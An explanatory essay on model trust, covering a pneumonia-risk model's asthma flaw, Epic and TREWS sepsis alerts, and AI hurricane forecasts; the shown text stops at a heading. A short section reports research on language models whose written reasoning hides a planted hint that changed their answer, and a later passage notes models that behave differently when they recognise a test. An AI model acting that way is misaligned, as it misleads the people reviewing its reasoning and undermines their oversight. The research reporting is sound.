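The project aimed to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home, where treatment is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11 per cent of whom had died. Each record held 46 findings from the start of the stay, including age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma, but none showed what treatment the patient then received.

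The researchers built eight models from 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352. They used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those had died. When they selected about 30 per cent of the patients, fewer than 1.5 per cent of those selected had died, whichever model they used. The models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. One model used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each finding a weight and adds up the weights. Cooper and colleagues estimated that showing a reliable difference between it and another model would take about 450,000 cases on average. One of the other models was a neural network with about 600 weights, which combined the findings in layers of calculation.

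*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) looks back on the project, in which Caruana had taken part, and reports a clearer lead for the neural networks. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on the 14,199 patients the lead was only about 0.02.

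One of the other methods produced rules that a person could read. According to one rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than patients in general. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than patients in general. Another reason, according to Caruana (2017), is that people with asthma often seek medical help sooner.

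The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they could not tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network that rated them as low risk would have put them in danger. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

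The developers were deciding whether to let doctors use the model at all. A doctor shown only a low risk percentage would have had to spot the problem from their own knowledge of asthma.

### Why an accurate prediction can do harm

Some invented figures show how the harm arises. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthma patients with pneumonia die with intensive care and 20 per cent die without it, while 10 per cent of other pneumonia patients die on ordinary wards. A hospital that has always given its asthma patients intensive care trains a model on its records, then starts sending home everyone whose predicted risk of death is below 8 per cent.

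| Invented example | 1,000 patients with asthma | 9,000 patients without |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 5% | 10% |
| Deaths if care stays as it was | 50 | 900 |
| Deaths if the hospital sends home everyone below 8% | 200 | 900 |

The prediction is right as long as nobody acts on it, and about 50 of the next 1,000 asthma patients die. Once the hospital uses it to decide who gets intensive care, 200 die. The model estimates P(death | asthma), the death rate among asthma patients treated as the hospital has always treated them. The decision depends on P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)), where "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an action that somebody imposes. More records from the same hospital would not help, because every asthma patient in them had intensive care, so the 20 per cent death rate without it does not appear in the data.

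Cooper and colleagues recognised this weakness in their data. Because their records covered only hospital patients, they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption is false for asthma patients. A model can also fail when it is moved to a new hospital with different patients, but here it fails with the same hospital and patients because using it changes the outcome.

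Caruana (2022) concludes that whether a model is correct depends on its use. The pneumonia model suits a health insurer, which can forecast deaths without changing anyone's treatment, but it needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose treatment.

A hospital with one free intensive care bed needs to know how much the bed would help each patient, and even a correct risk prediction does not measure that. In the example, intensive care lowers an asthma patient's risk by 15 percentage points. If it lowered another patient's risk from 10 per cent to 8, the asthma patient should get the bed, although a ranking by predicted risk would put the other patient first.

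### A model that doctors can read and edit

Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. It has a graph for each of the 46 findings, showing how many points each value adds to a patient's risk score or takes away from it. Ten more charts cover pairs of findings that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. The model adds up the points and converts the total into a probability:

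probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The baseline score is about −2.2, which gives a probability of 10 per cent. A fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more, which raises the score to at least about −1.2 and the probability to at least about 23 per cent.

| Model | AUC | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Random forests (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 | No |
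| LogitBoost (another combination of simple models) | 0.849 | No |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | Yes |
| GA2M | 0.858 | Yes |

The differences are small, but making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients in the last two groups had also received earlier and more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on this work, the 1990s neural network had probably learned the pattern for chest pain and a similar one for heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had produced no rules about them. The developers' worry about other hidden faults seems to have been justified.

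A doctor can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but the prediction is still too low. In the invented example, the model would predict a risk of about 10 per cent for asthma patients, when their risk without intensive care is 20 per cent. That prediction would keep them in hospital under the 8 per cent rule, but give them no priority for intensive care. To redraw the graph correctly, the doctor needs evidence from outside these records.

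Removing asthma from the data and retraining could work less well, because the new model might relearn part of the pattern from wheezing, another of the 46 findings. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing findings and retraining changes some of the model's graphs.

### Checking whether a relation is causal

A reviewer checking a model has to start from the action it will guide. If the plan is to send home everyone whose predicted risk of death is below 8 per cent, the reviewer can ask whose care would change. Knowing only that the model predicts the risk of death gives the reviewer little to work with.

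The reviewer can then draw the assumed causes as arrows. One arrow runs from asthma to death, because asthma makes pneumonia worse. Another runs from asthma to intensive care, and a third from intensive care to survival. The records show only the combined result. Sending asthma patients home removes the protection of intensive care but leaves the harm from asthma. If these patients also survive because they seek help early, sending them home would not remove that protection. The drawing doesn't prove these assumptions, but it shows which ones the decision depends on.

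A randomised trial gives stronger evidence. Cooper and colleagues ruled out assigning patients at random to hospital or home, because some severely ill people would end up at home. They suggested randomising doctors instead, so that some had the model's advice and others did not. The model would pass if patients whose doctors had the advice did at least as well as the other patients and more of them stayed at home.

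Such a trial could still miss the asthma problem. If only 100 of 10,000 patients had asthma, the invented figures imply 15 extra deaths on top of about 1,000, and chance could easily move the total by 30. The researchers would have to count deaths among asthma patients separately. The trial would also test the doctors, because a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous may ignore the model's advice and so hide the error.

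When a trial is impossible, researchers may be able to use a natural experiment. If the intensive care unit was sometimes full, they could compare asthma patients who arrived then with those who arrived when it had beds. This works only if both groups were equally ill, which is doubtful if the beds ran out during a bad week for flu. Cooper and colleagues planned to study records that included patients treated at home, but doctors tend to keep sicker patients in hospital, so the home and hospital patients would differ from the start.

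Expert review of each term takes less work, and it caught the asthma rule. It can also expose oddities in the data, as when the GA2M's graph for heart rate looked strange because 91 per cent of patients had a recorded rate of zero, the code for both normal and missing values. But a false relation that fits an expert's expectations will probably pass review. Experts can also find an explanation for almost any result. The pneumonia risk jumps slightly at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or health insurance. They add that they cannot yet tell whether the jump has such a cause or is a chance pattern in the data.

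### What an explanation of a model leaves out

The GA2M's graphs show exactly how the model calculates a patient's risk, but not what makes patients ill. Caruana and colleagues' other model, which predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days, illustrates the difference. It gave one patient a 93 per cent chance of returning, and the six largest contributions to that figure were all drugs, including chemotherapy and a treatment for the nausea it causes.

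Someone who read this list as causes might withhold the drugs, but a doctor would more likely conclude that the patient has a cancer that is not responding well to treatment. The model contains only the association between high doses and readmission, so the doctor has to infer the cancer. An explanation can therefore help a reader who knows enough medicine notice a relation that would be dangerous to act on, but it cannot confirm that a reasonable-looking relation is causal.

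### Do people decide better when they know the causes?

People seem to value causal explanations. Researchers use "causability" to mean how well an explanation helps someone form a causal understanding of an output that rests on correlations. *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance* (Shin, 2021) studied this in news recommendation. Explanations of why the service recommended an article increased users' trust, and understanding those explanations gave users "emotional confidence".

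These results concern how people perceived a low-stakes service and do not show that the explanations were causally correct. It can also be hard to establish what influences what in such research. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a questionnaire study, acknowledges that people who already trust a system may come to feel they understand it.

Clinicians respond to explanations in a similar way. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried a model that predicts which of four treatments a patient needs. The display helped the psychologists trust the model by showing evidence for and against each prediction, as in their own reasoning, but they would rely on it only for low-risk work such as screening before an interview.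 An explanation could resemble clinical reasoning in this way and still rest on non-causal relations.

Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, tested decisions directly by asking people recruited online multiple-choice questions about everyday problems. They gave some participants, chosen at random, correct causal information as text or as a diagram with arrows. One question asked how a new student could avoid gaining weight (the right answer was to maintain a healthy diet). Another asked how a man with type 2 diabetes should handle an evening at a fast-food restaurant. The table shows the percentage of people who answered correctly.

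| Question and participants | People | No causal information | Text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, experiment 1 | 1,718 | 88.8 | 82.7 | 80.1 |
| Weight, experiment 3 | 567 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 77.4 |
| Diabetes, experiment 2, people without type 2 diabetes | 559 | 69.9 | not tested | 86.6 |
| Diabetes, experiment 3, people without diabetes | 320 | 66.9 | not tested | 86.6 |
| Diabetes, experiment 2, people with type 2 diabetes | 23 | 61.5 | not tested | 50.0 |

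Causal information made answers worse on weight, which most people have experience with, and better on diabetes among people who did not have it. With a diagram, the share of people who felt very confident also fell from 82.6 to 69.5 per cent on weight and rose from 41.7 to 68.8 per cent on diabetes. There were too few answers from people with diabetes for their result to be useful, since it compares 8 correct answers out of 13 with 5 out of 10.

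Zheng and colleagues think that people struggle to combine new causal information with what they already believe. Their fourth experiment supports this only in part. On made-up problems about conveyor belts, robots and aliens, about 80 per cent of answers were correct, so people could evidently read the diagrams. On a question about retirement savings, causal information cut correct answers from 70.3 to 58.0 per cent. That drop did not clearly depend on whether people had managed retirement investments or considered themselves knowledgeable, so experience cannot be the whole explanation. On a new diabetes question, causal information no longer clearly helped people without diabetes.

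In a later study, *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people four questions about health and money. People answered correctly 61.6 per cent of the time with no causal information, 53.5 per cent when it was given as text and 50.1 per cent when it was given as a diagram. Many went beyond what they had read and relied on their own preferences or on guesses about what was practical. One participant called a healthy diet the hardest thing to maintain, and another called it one of the easier options.

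Among people who saw a diagram, those who relied on it alone did better. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite *Less is more*, earlier work in which people made better decisions when shown only the relevant causal paths and worse decisions when given extra information. A designer might therefore help a doctor more by showing only the one arrow that bears on the decision, rather than a complete diagram.

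None of these participants had to accept or reject an AI's recommendation, so the experiments are better evidence about the quality of decisions than about acceptance. They may not apply to experts either. A doctor knows far more about pneumonia than most people know about weight, and in Zheng and colleagues' fourth experiment people's opinion of their own knowledge was a poor guide to what they knew. Still, the experiments give a reason not to judge causal information by whether users like it. In the first, people who found the diagram helpful were right 80.7 per cent of the time and those who did not were right 86.5 per cent of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

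### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

Language models are harder for experts to review. The GA2M's graphs are the calculation itself, so a doctor who reads them sees what the model uses. A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers (a "chain of thought"), but this text is not guaranteed to reflect how it reached the answer.

A common test is to plant a hint that points to a wrong answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which the model switches to the suggested answer while its written reasoning hardly changes and never mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently did this. In a hospital, the hint might be a line in a referral letter suggesting the patient is probably fine to go home. A model could follow that line but give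 the patient's age and blood pressure as its reasons, and a doctor who reviewed those reasons would find nothing wrong with them.

Other tests interfere with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes three from earlier work: asking for the answer without reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, and rewording it. If a serious mistake leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably was not using that part of the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* also requires completeness, meaning that the reasoning includes everything in the question that affected the answer. Reasoning that omits a planted hint fails this requirement if the hint affected the answer.

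*Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when good performance depends on it, but that a model may also keep writing long after its answer is fixed. A doctor therefore cannot tell from the text alone whether the reasoning produced the answer.

*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes a check that needs no access to the model's internal workings. The tester changes the factor given as decisive in the model's explanation and sees whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. A doctor could delete "asthma" from a patient's notes and see whether the predicted risk rises. A rise would confirm that the model had used asthma as its explanation described, but the doctor would still not know whether an asthma patient could safely go home.

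## Transferability: sepsis warning systems in American hospitals

A model can also fail because the patients it is used on differ from those in its training data. When a sepsis warning system fails this way, staff get false alarms.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality. Many American hospitals therefore use software that scans patients' records and alerts staff when a patient's risk of sepsis looks high.

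### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a form of logistic regression that used the same weights for every hospital and gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes.

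In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's medical centre published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, a test on patients whose data had not been used to build it. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7 per cent. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a patient with sepsis above one without, was 0.63. Epic's fact sheet had put it at 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

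Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

The first version of the model used antibiotics as one of its predictors, so a doctor who already suspected an infection and prescribed them could raise the patient's score. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary on sepsis systems, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases. This fell to 63 per cent when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 per cent when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The commentary concludes that the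 model was detecting clinicians' suspicion rather than physiological signs of sepsis. Such a model can be accurate on past records but give doctors very little new information.

Results also varied between hospitals. Published AUCs for the first version range from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. One likely reason is that chemotherapy and chronic disease can produce abnormal test results without infection. Wong and colleagues list several studies that found the model performed poorly, including *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive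 model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which tested it in two county emergency departments outside Michigan.

### One true alert in eight

The Michigan researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model issued alerts in 6,971 hospital stays (18 per cent) and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33 per cent). Only 12 per cent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

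Seven per cent of patients had sepsis. The rate was 12 per cent among patients with an alert and 5 per cent among those without one. Staff often learned nothing new from an alert because doctors were already treating the patient. The system flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

Suppose checking an alert takes five minutes. Finding one patient with sepsis would then take 40 minutes, and finding one whose treatment was late would take more than three hours. The nurse has other patients to care for during that time. After a week of such checks, the nurse could reasonably finish the current task before looking at the next alert, and later perhaps not look at all. This is alert fatigue, in which people respond less and less to warnings, including true ones, because so many have been false.

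Calibrated trust would be of limited help here. A nurse whose trust matched the model's reliability would have little trust in any of its alerts, and a model with an AUC of 0.63 is a poor guide to which alerts are more likely to be correct.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. If staff in Michigan had responded to 13 per cent of alerts at random, they would have acted on about 110 of the 843 true ones, or 4 per cent of all the sepsis cases. Nurses would probably choose better than at random, since they can see the patient.

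Healthcare IT News reported that Epic responded by pointing to a higher threshold for alerts that go to doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it could only add to the 1,709 missed cases. Staff would be less likely to notice missed cases than false alarms, because a missed case produces no alert to reject. A hospital that judged the system by staff complaints could therefore raise the threshold and see complaints fall while the system missed more sepsis.

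### Why clinicians answered TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) and introduced it in five hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington. In 2022 they published studies of its use from April 2018 to March 2020. The table compares TREWS with the first Epic model.

| | Epic, version 1 (Michigan) | TREWS (five hospitals) |
|---|---|---|
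| Hospital visits | 38,455 | 469,419 |
| Visits with sepsis | 2,552 (6.6%) | 9,805 (2.1%) |
| Visits with an alert | 6,971 (18%) | 31,591 (6.7%) |
| Sepsis cases caught | 843 (33%) | 8,033 (82%) |
| Share of alerts that were true | 12% | 25% |

The two studies differed in how they defined sepsis and handled timing. The Michigan researchers discarded scores that came after a clinician had stepped in, while the 82 per cent figure for TREWS seems to include patients already on antibiotics. When the Johns Hopkins researchers looked at treatment times, they kept only patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within the next 24 hours. That left 3,775 patients, fewer than half of the cases caught. Even so, TREWS had twice the share of true alerts in hospitals where sepsis was much rarer, which makes a high share harder to achieve.

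Clinicians entered a judgement on 89 per cent of the TREWS alerts, and on 73 per cent within three hours, but they confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the patients they judged. The published figures allow a rough check on whether they accepted the right alerts. They confirmed 71 per cent of the alerts on patients who had sepsis by the researchers' later criteria, and about 25 per cent of the alerts on patients who did not. They could therefore tell the two groups apart, though they relied too little on some correct alerts and too much on some false ones. The true error rates could be lower, because the criteria are imperfect and a doctor may correctly reject an alert hours before sepsis develops.

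The response to an alert depended more on the clinician than on the patient. When the patient had sepsis, emergency department staff were 22 per cent more likely than others to evaluate the alert within three hours, and so were clinicians who had recently dealt with another alert. Clinicians also responded better during the morning shift and when the patient was over 70. They responded worse when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, so even a fairly accurate system can cause fatigue.

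Clinicians were also more likely to reject a true alert during evening and night shifts, and when the patient was younger, lacked typical symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in other ways. This is a problem for the designers because doctors can often recognise a typical case without help, so an alert could add most in the unusual cases where they were most inclined to reject it.

The design of TREWS probably helped. It shows an icon in the patient list without interrupting the clinician. Clicking the icon brings up the factors behind the alert and the state of the patient's treatment, followed by a question about whether the patient has sepsis. A children's system described in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) instead interrupts the nurse and prompts staff to gather for a "sepsis huddle". An interruption is harder to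 miss, but each false alarm disrupts work unnecessarily.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports interviews with 20 clinicians at a 285-bed community hospital that used TREWS. The clinicians saw themselves as working in partnership with the system rather than handing over their judgement to it. They could come to trust it through experience and the endorsement of colleagues, without a deep understanding of machine learning. The hospital had previously used a pop-up alert based on fixed rules, so the clinicians may have been comparing TREWS with something more irritating. Interviews with 20 users at one hospital also cannot show how common these views were.

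A physician quoted in the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* gives the simpler explanation that clinicians responded because they "came to trust the alerts". But staff also had training sessions before the launch and colleagues who championed the system.

### Earlier treatment and fewer deaths

Patients with sepsis whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours had antibiotic orders 1.85 hours sooner, at the median, than those whose clinicians dismissed it or did not respond in time. When clinicians either confirmed or dismissed the alert within three hours, the difference was 1.12 hours. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* also credits TREWS with fewer deaths from sepsis and shorter organ failure. It calls the study behind this a trial, but the researchers observed what clinicians did and compared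 the results, without randomly assigning which patients' clinicians would see or confirm an alert.

Doctors may order antibiotics sooner after confirming an alert than after dismissing one, even if the alert has no effect. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert and order antibiotics, but would have ordered them anyway. A doctor who dismisses the alert thinks the patient does not have sepsis, and so will probably order them later. Part of the 1.85-hour difference therefore reflects the doctor's opinion about whether the patient has sepsis.

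The comparison of deaths has a similar problem, because doctors more often dismissed alerts on severely ill patients, who were more likely to die whatever the doctor did. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences such as age, symptoms and severity, but they could not adjust for what a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down. They also could not measure unnecessary antibiotics, the most obvious harm from accepting false alerts. The university and two of the researchers are entitled to revenue under a licence agreement with a company, Bayesian Health, which is another reason to want an independent test.

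A trial could show clinicians alerts for a random half of patients and compare deaths in the two halves, whether or not clinicians responded to the alerts. This is feasible, since Wong and colleagues cite a randomised test of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department.

### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients, whereas the first version used the same weights everywhere. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

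Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally first. Two were university centres in Michigan and Oregon that treat complicated cases. The others were Emory, which has a mix of university and community hospitals, and MetroHealth, a large public-service hospital in Cleveland. For each health system, the researchers chose the threshold that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

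| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts that were true, counting each visit once | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

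The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same visits, the old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7 to 14 per cent of its alerts were true. The new version also did reasonably well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, so it seems to depend less on what doctors already think.

The threshold does not transfer, though. A threshold of 37 caught 60 per cent of cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. Higher accuracy also does not guarantee a larger share of true alerts. Of every 1,000 visits to MetroHealth, about 18 involved sepsis. The model caught 11 of these and raised about 39 false alarms. In Oregon, about 64 visits in 1,000 involved sepsis, and the model caught 38 and raised 112 false alarms. Because more patients in Oregon have sepsis, a nurse there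 would see a larger share of true alerts, even though the model is less accurate.

These results leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before the result of a basic blood test was available. The model cannot score them reliably. If they count as missed cases, the share of sepsis cases caught falls from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent in Michigan and 54 per cent at Emory.

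Counting each visit once also makes the alerts look more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* argues that many evaluations are not comprehensive, and that researchers often judge a model by a measure such as a patient's highest score. A Michigan patient typically had 93 scores, any of which could cross the threshold. Only 2 to 4 per cent of the individual scores above the threshold came within four hours before sepsis. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

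Vaidya, a health-technology journalist, describes a 2026 meta-analysis of Epic's prediction tools. An Epic spokesperson replied that the meta-analysis mostly covered first-generation models, and cited the test at four health systems as independent validation of the current model. The test is fair evidence of the model's accuracy, but it did not measure deaths or include any hospital that had skipped the local training.

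### Testing a model for a new hospital

Hospitals commonly install sepsis warning systems without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues. The most direct check is to run the model on records from the new site. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. They tested Sepsis Watch, which Duke University's health system developed, in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community provider.

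In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) tried to apply TREWScore, a forerunner of TREWS, to more than 70,000 intensive care stays and ran into problems with the setting, the predictors and the outcome. A model built for one kind of ward may have to work in another, and a new hospital may not record every measurement the model uses or may define the illness differently. Any of these could cause a poor result, so researchers need to resolve them before blaming the model.

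A model can work well on average but badly for one group of patients. Wong and colleagues compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those they would expect from each group's rate of sepsis. But some groups were very small. The Michigan data included only 32 visits by Asian patients with sepsis, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients but nobody sees its alerts. The Johns Hopkins researchers ran TREWS in the background at each hospital to monitor how many alerts it raised, then piloted it with some of the staff before launching it fully. Once staff respond to alerts, their responses change the results used to judge the alerts, and a silent trial avoids this problem. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that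 Wong and colleagues used, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. An alert can also prompt treatment that prevents organ damage, which makes it look like a false alarm. The pneumonia model had a related weakness, because the care that asthma patients received had changed the outcomes in its training data.

Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both Epic versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A silent trial also cannot measure alert fatigue, because staff see no alerts to ignore. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses a further difficulty with language models. Some recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

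A model that passes all these checks can still get worse as patients, treatments or working habits change. Researchers call this drift and look for it by repeating the test on later patients, although this helps little with events rarer than any in the training data. The pandemic brought a sudden change of this kind, and *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and during it. Hospitals can count alerts every day without waiting for diagnoses. A jump could mean that more patients have sepsis or that a new virus produces similar readings, and hospitals can tell which only by checking the eventual diagnoses. The Johns Hopkins researchers therefore kept monitoring TREWS after its launch, with weekly emails on how many alerts it raised, how well it performed and whether clinicians were still responding.

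## Confidence: hurricane forecasters and AI weather models

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center in Miami began using AI models in their official forecasts in 2025. The best model's predictions come without reasons, but the forecasters still gave it weight and wrote that they did so because of its record. A forecast has no effect on where a hurricane goes, and within five days everyone can see whether it was right. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert, by contrast, may never learn whether the alert was right, because treatment can change the outcome.

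### Two ways to predict a storm

The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains how physics-based and AI weather models differ. Both start from current conditions, such as pressure, wind and temperature. A physics-based model then uses a supercomputer to solve the equations of the atmosphere, while an AI model applies relationships learned from decades of past weather. The AI model runs much faster, so forecasters can run it many more times and see a wider range of possible outcomes.

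Google DeepMind introduced its hurricane model in June 2025. According to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), the company trained it on past global weather and on 45 years of tropical cyclone records. Michigan Public (2025) reports that DeepMind's engineers worked closely with scientists at the centre and at Colorado State University, so the forecasters knew something about the model before they used it.

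Forecasters still could not see why the AI model predicted what it did. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), University of Miami hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy admits he is "a little uncomfortable" with this, because meteorologists like to know why an answer is right.

There may be no explanation that a forecaster could use in time. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search. The explainer knows *R* concepts, including the one to be explained, and shares *K* of them with the listener, but does not know which. The explainer tries one concept after another until one is familiar to the listener. In the simplest version, where every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

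attempts = *R* / (*K* + 1)

An explanation takes 100 attempts on average when 9 of 1,000 concepts are in common, and 10 attempts when 99 are. If each attempt takes time, even honest and well-informed people may sensibly give up before they succeed. Hurricane forecasters have three hours between the start of a forecast cycle and publication. Truong and colleagues argue that people who give up fall back on trust, and that trust is an inferior substitute because someone who accepts an answer without understanding it cannot adapt it to new circumstances.

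### DeepMind's first season

The centre publishes a five-day forecast for each storm every six hours and scores its forecasts after the season. Track error is the distance between the predicted and actual position of the storm's centre. Intensity error is the difference between predicted and actual maximum wind speed. The table gives average errors for the 2025 Atlantic season, taken from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres and a knot is 1.15 miles per hour.

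| | Track, 2 days (nautical miles) | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Intensity, 2 days (knots) | Intensity, 3 days | Intensity, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| HCCA (blend of models) | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| HAFS-A (physics, regional) | 71.9 | 107.1 | 180.2 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
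| European model (physics, global) | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| American GFS (physics, global) | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
| Baseline | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 37.3 |

The baseline is a simple statistical forecast from the behaviour of past storms and the current storm's motion. It shows how hard the season was. Forecasters use it to calculate skill:

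skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

DeepMind's three-day track forecasts had a skill of 77 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the official forecast. If the forecasters had copied DeepMind's track, their three-day error would have been 18 per cent smaller, but their five-day error would have been 3 per cent larger.

In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model beat the official five-day track forecast by a wider margin (an error of 87.3 nautical miles against 111.9), but its three-day intensity forecast was worse than the official one (an error of 12.9 knots against 10.5). A forecaster there would have done best to accept the model's track and ignore its wind speeds.

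In hindsight, the forecasters relied on DeepMind too little for tracks. But they had no such table when the season began, and the model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms. The evidence is also weaker than 103 three-day forecasts would suggest, because they came from only about eleven storms, and a model that predicts one storm well will do well on many forecasts in a row. The official forecast also doesn't show how well people forecast without AI, because the forecasters were already using DeepMind's output.

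In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. That fits the 2023 to 2025 record in Cangialosi and colleagues' report, but not the 2025 Atlantic track forecasts for up to three days ahead.

### Hurricane Melissa

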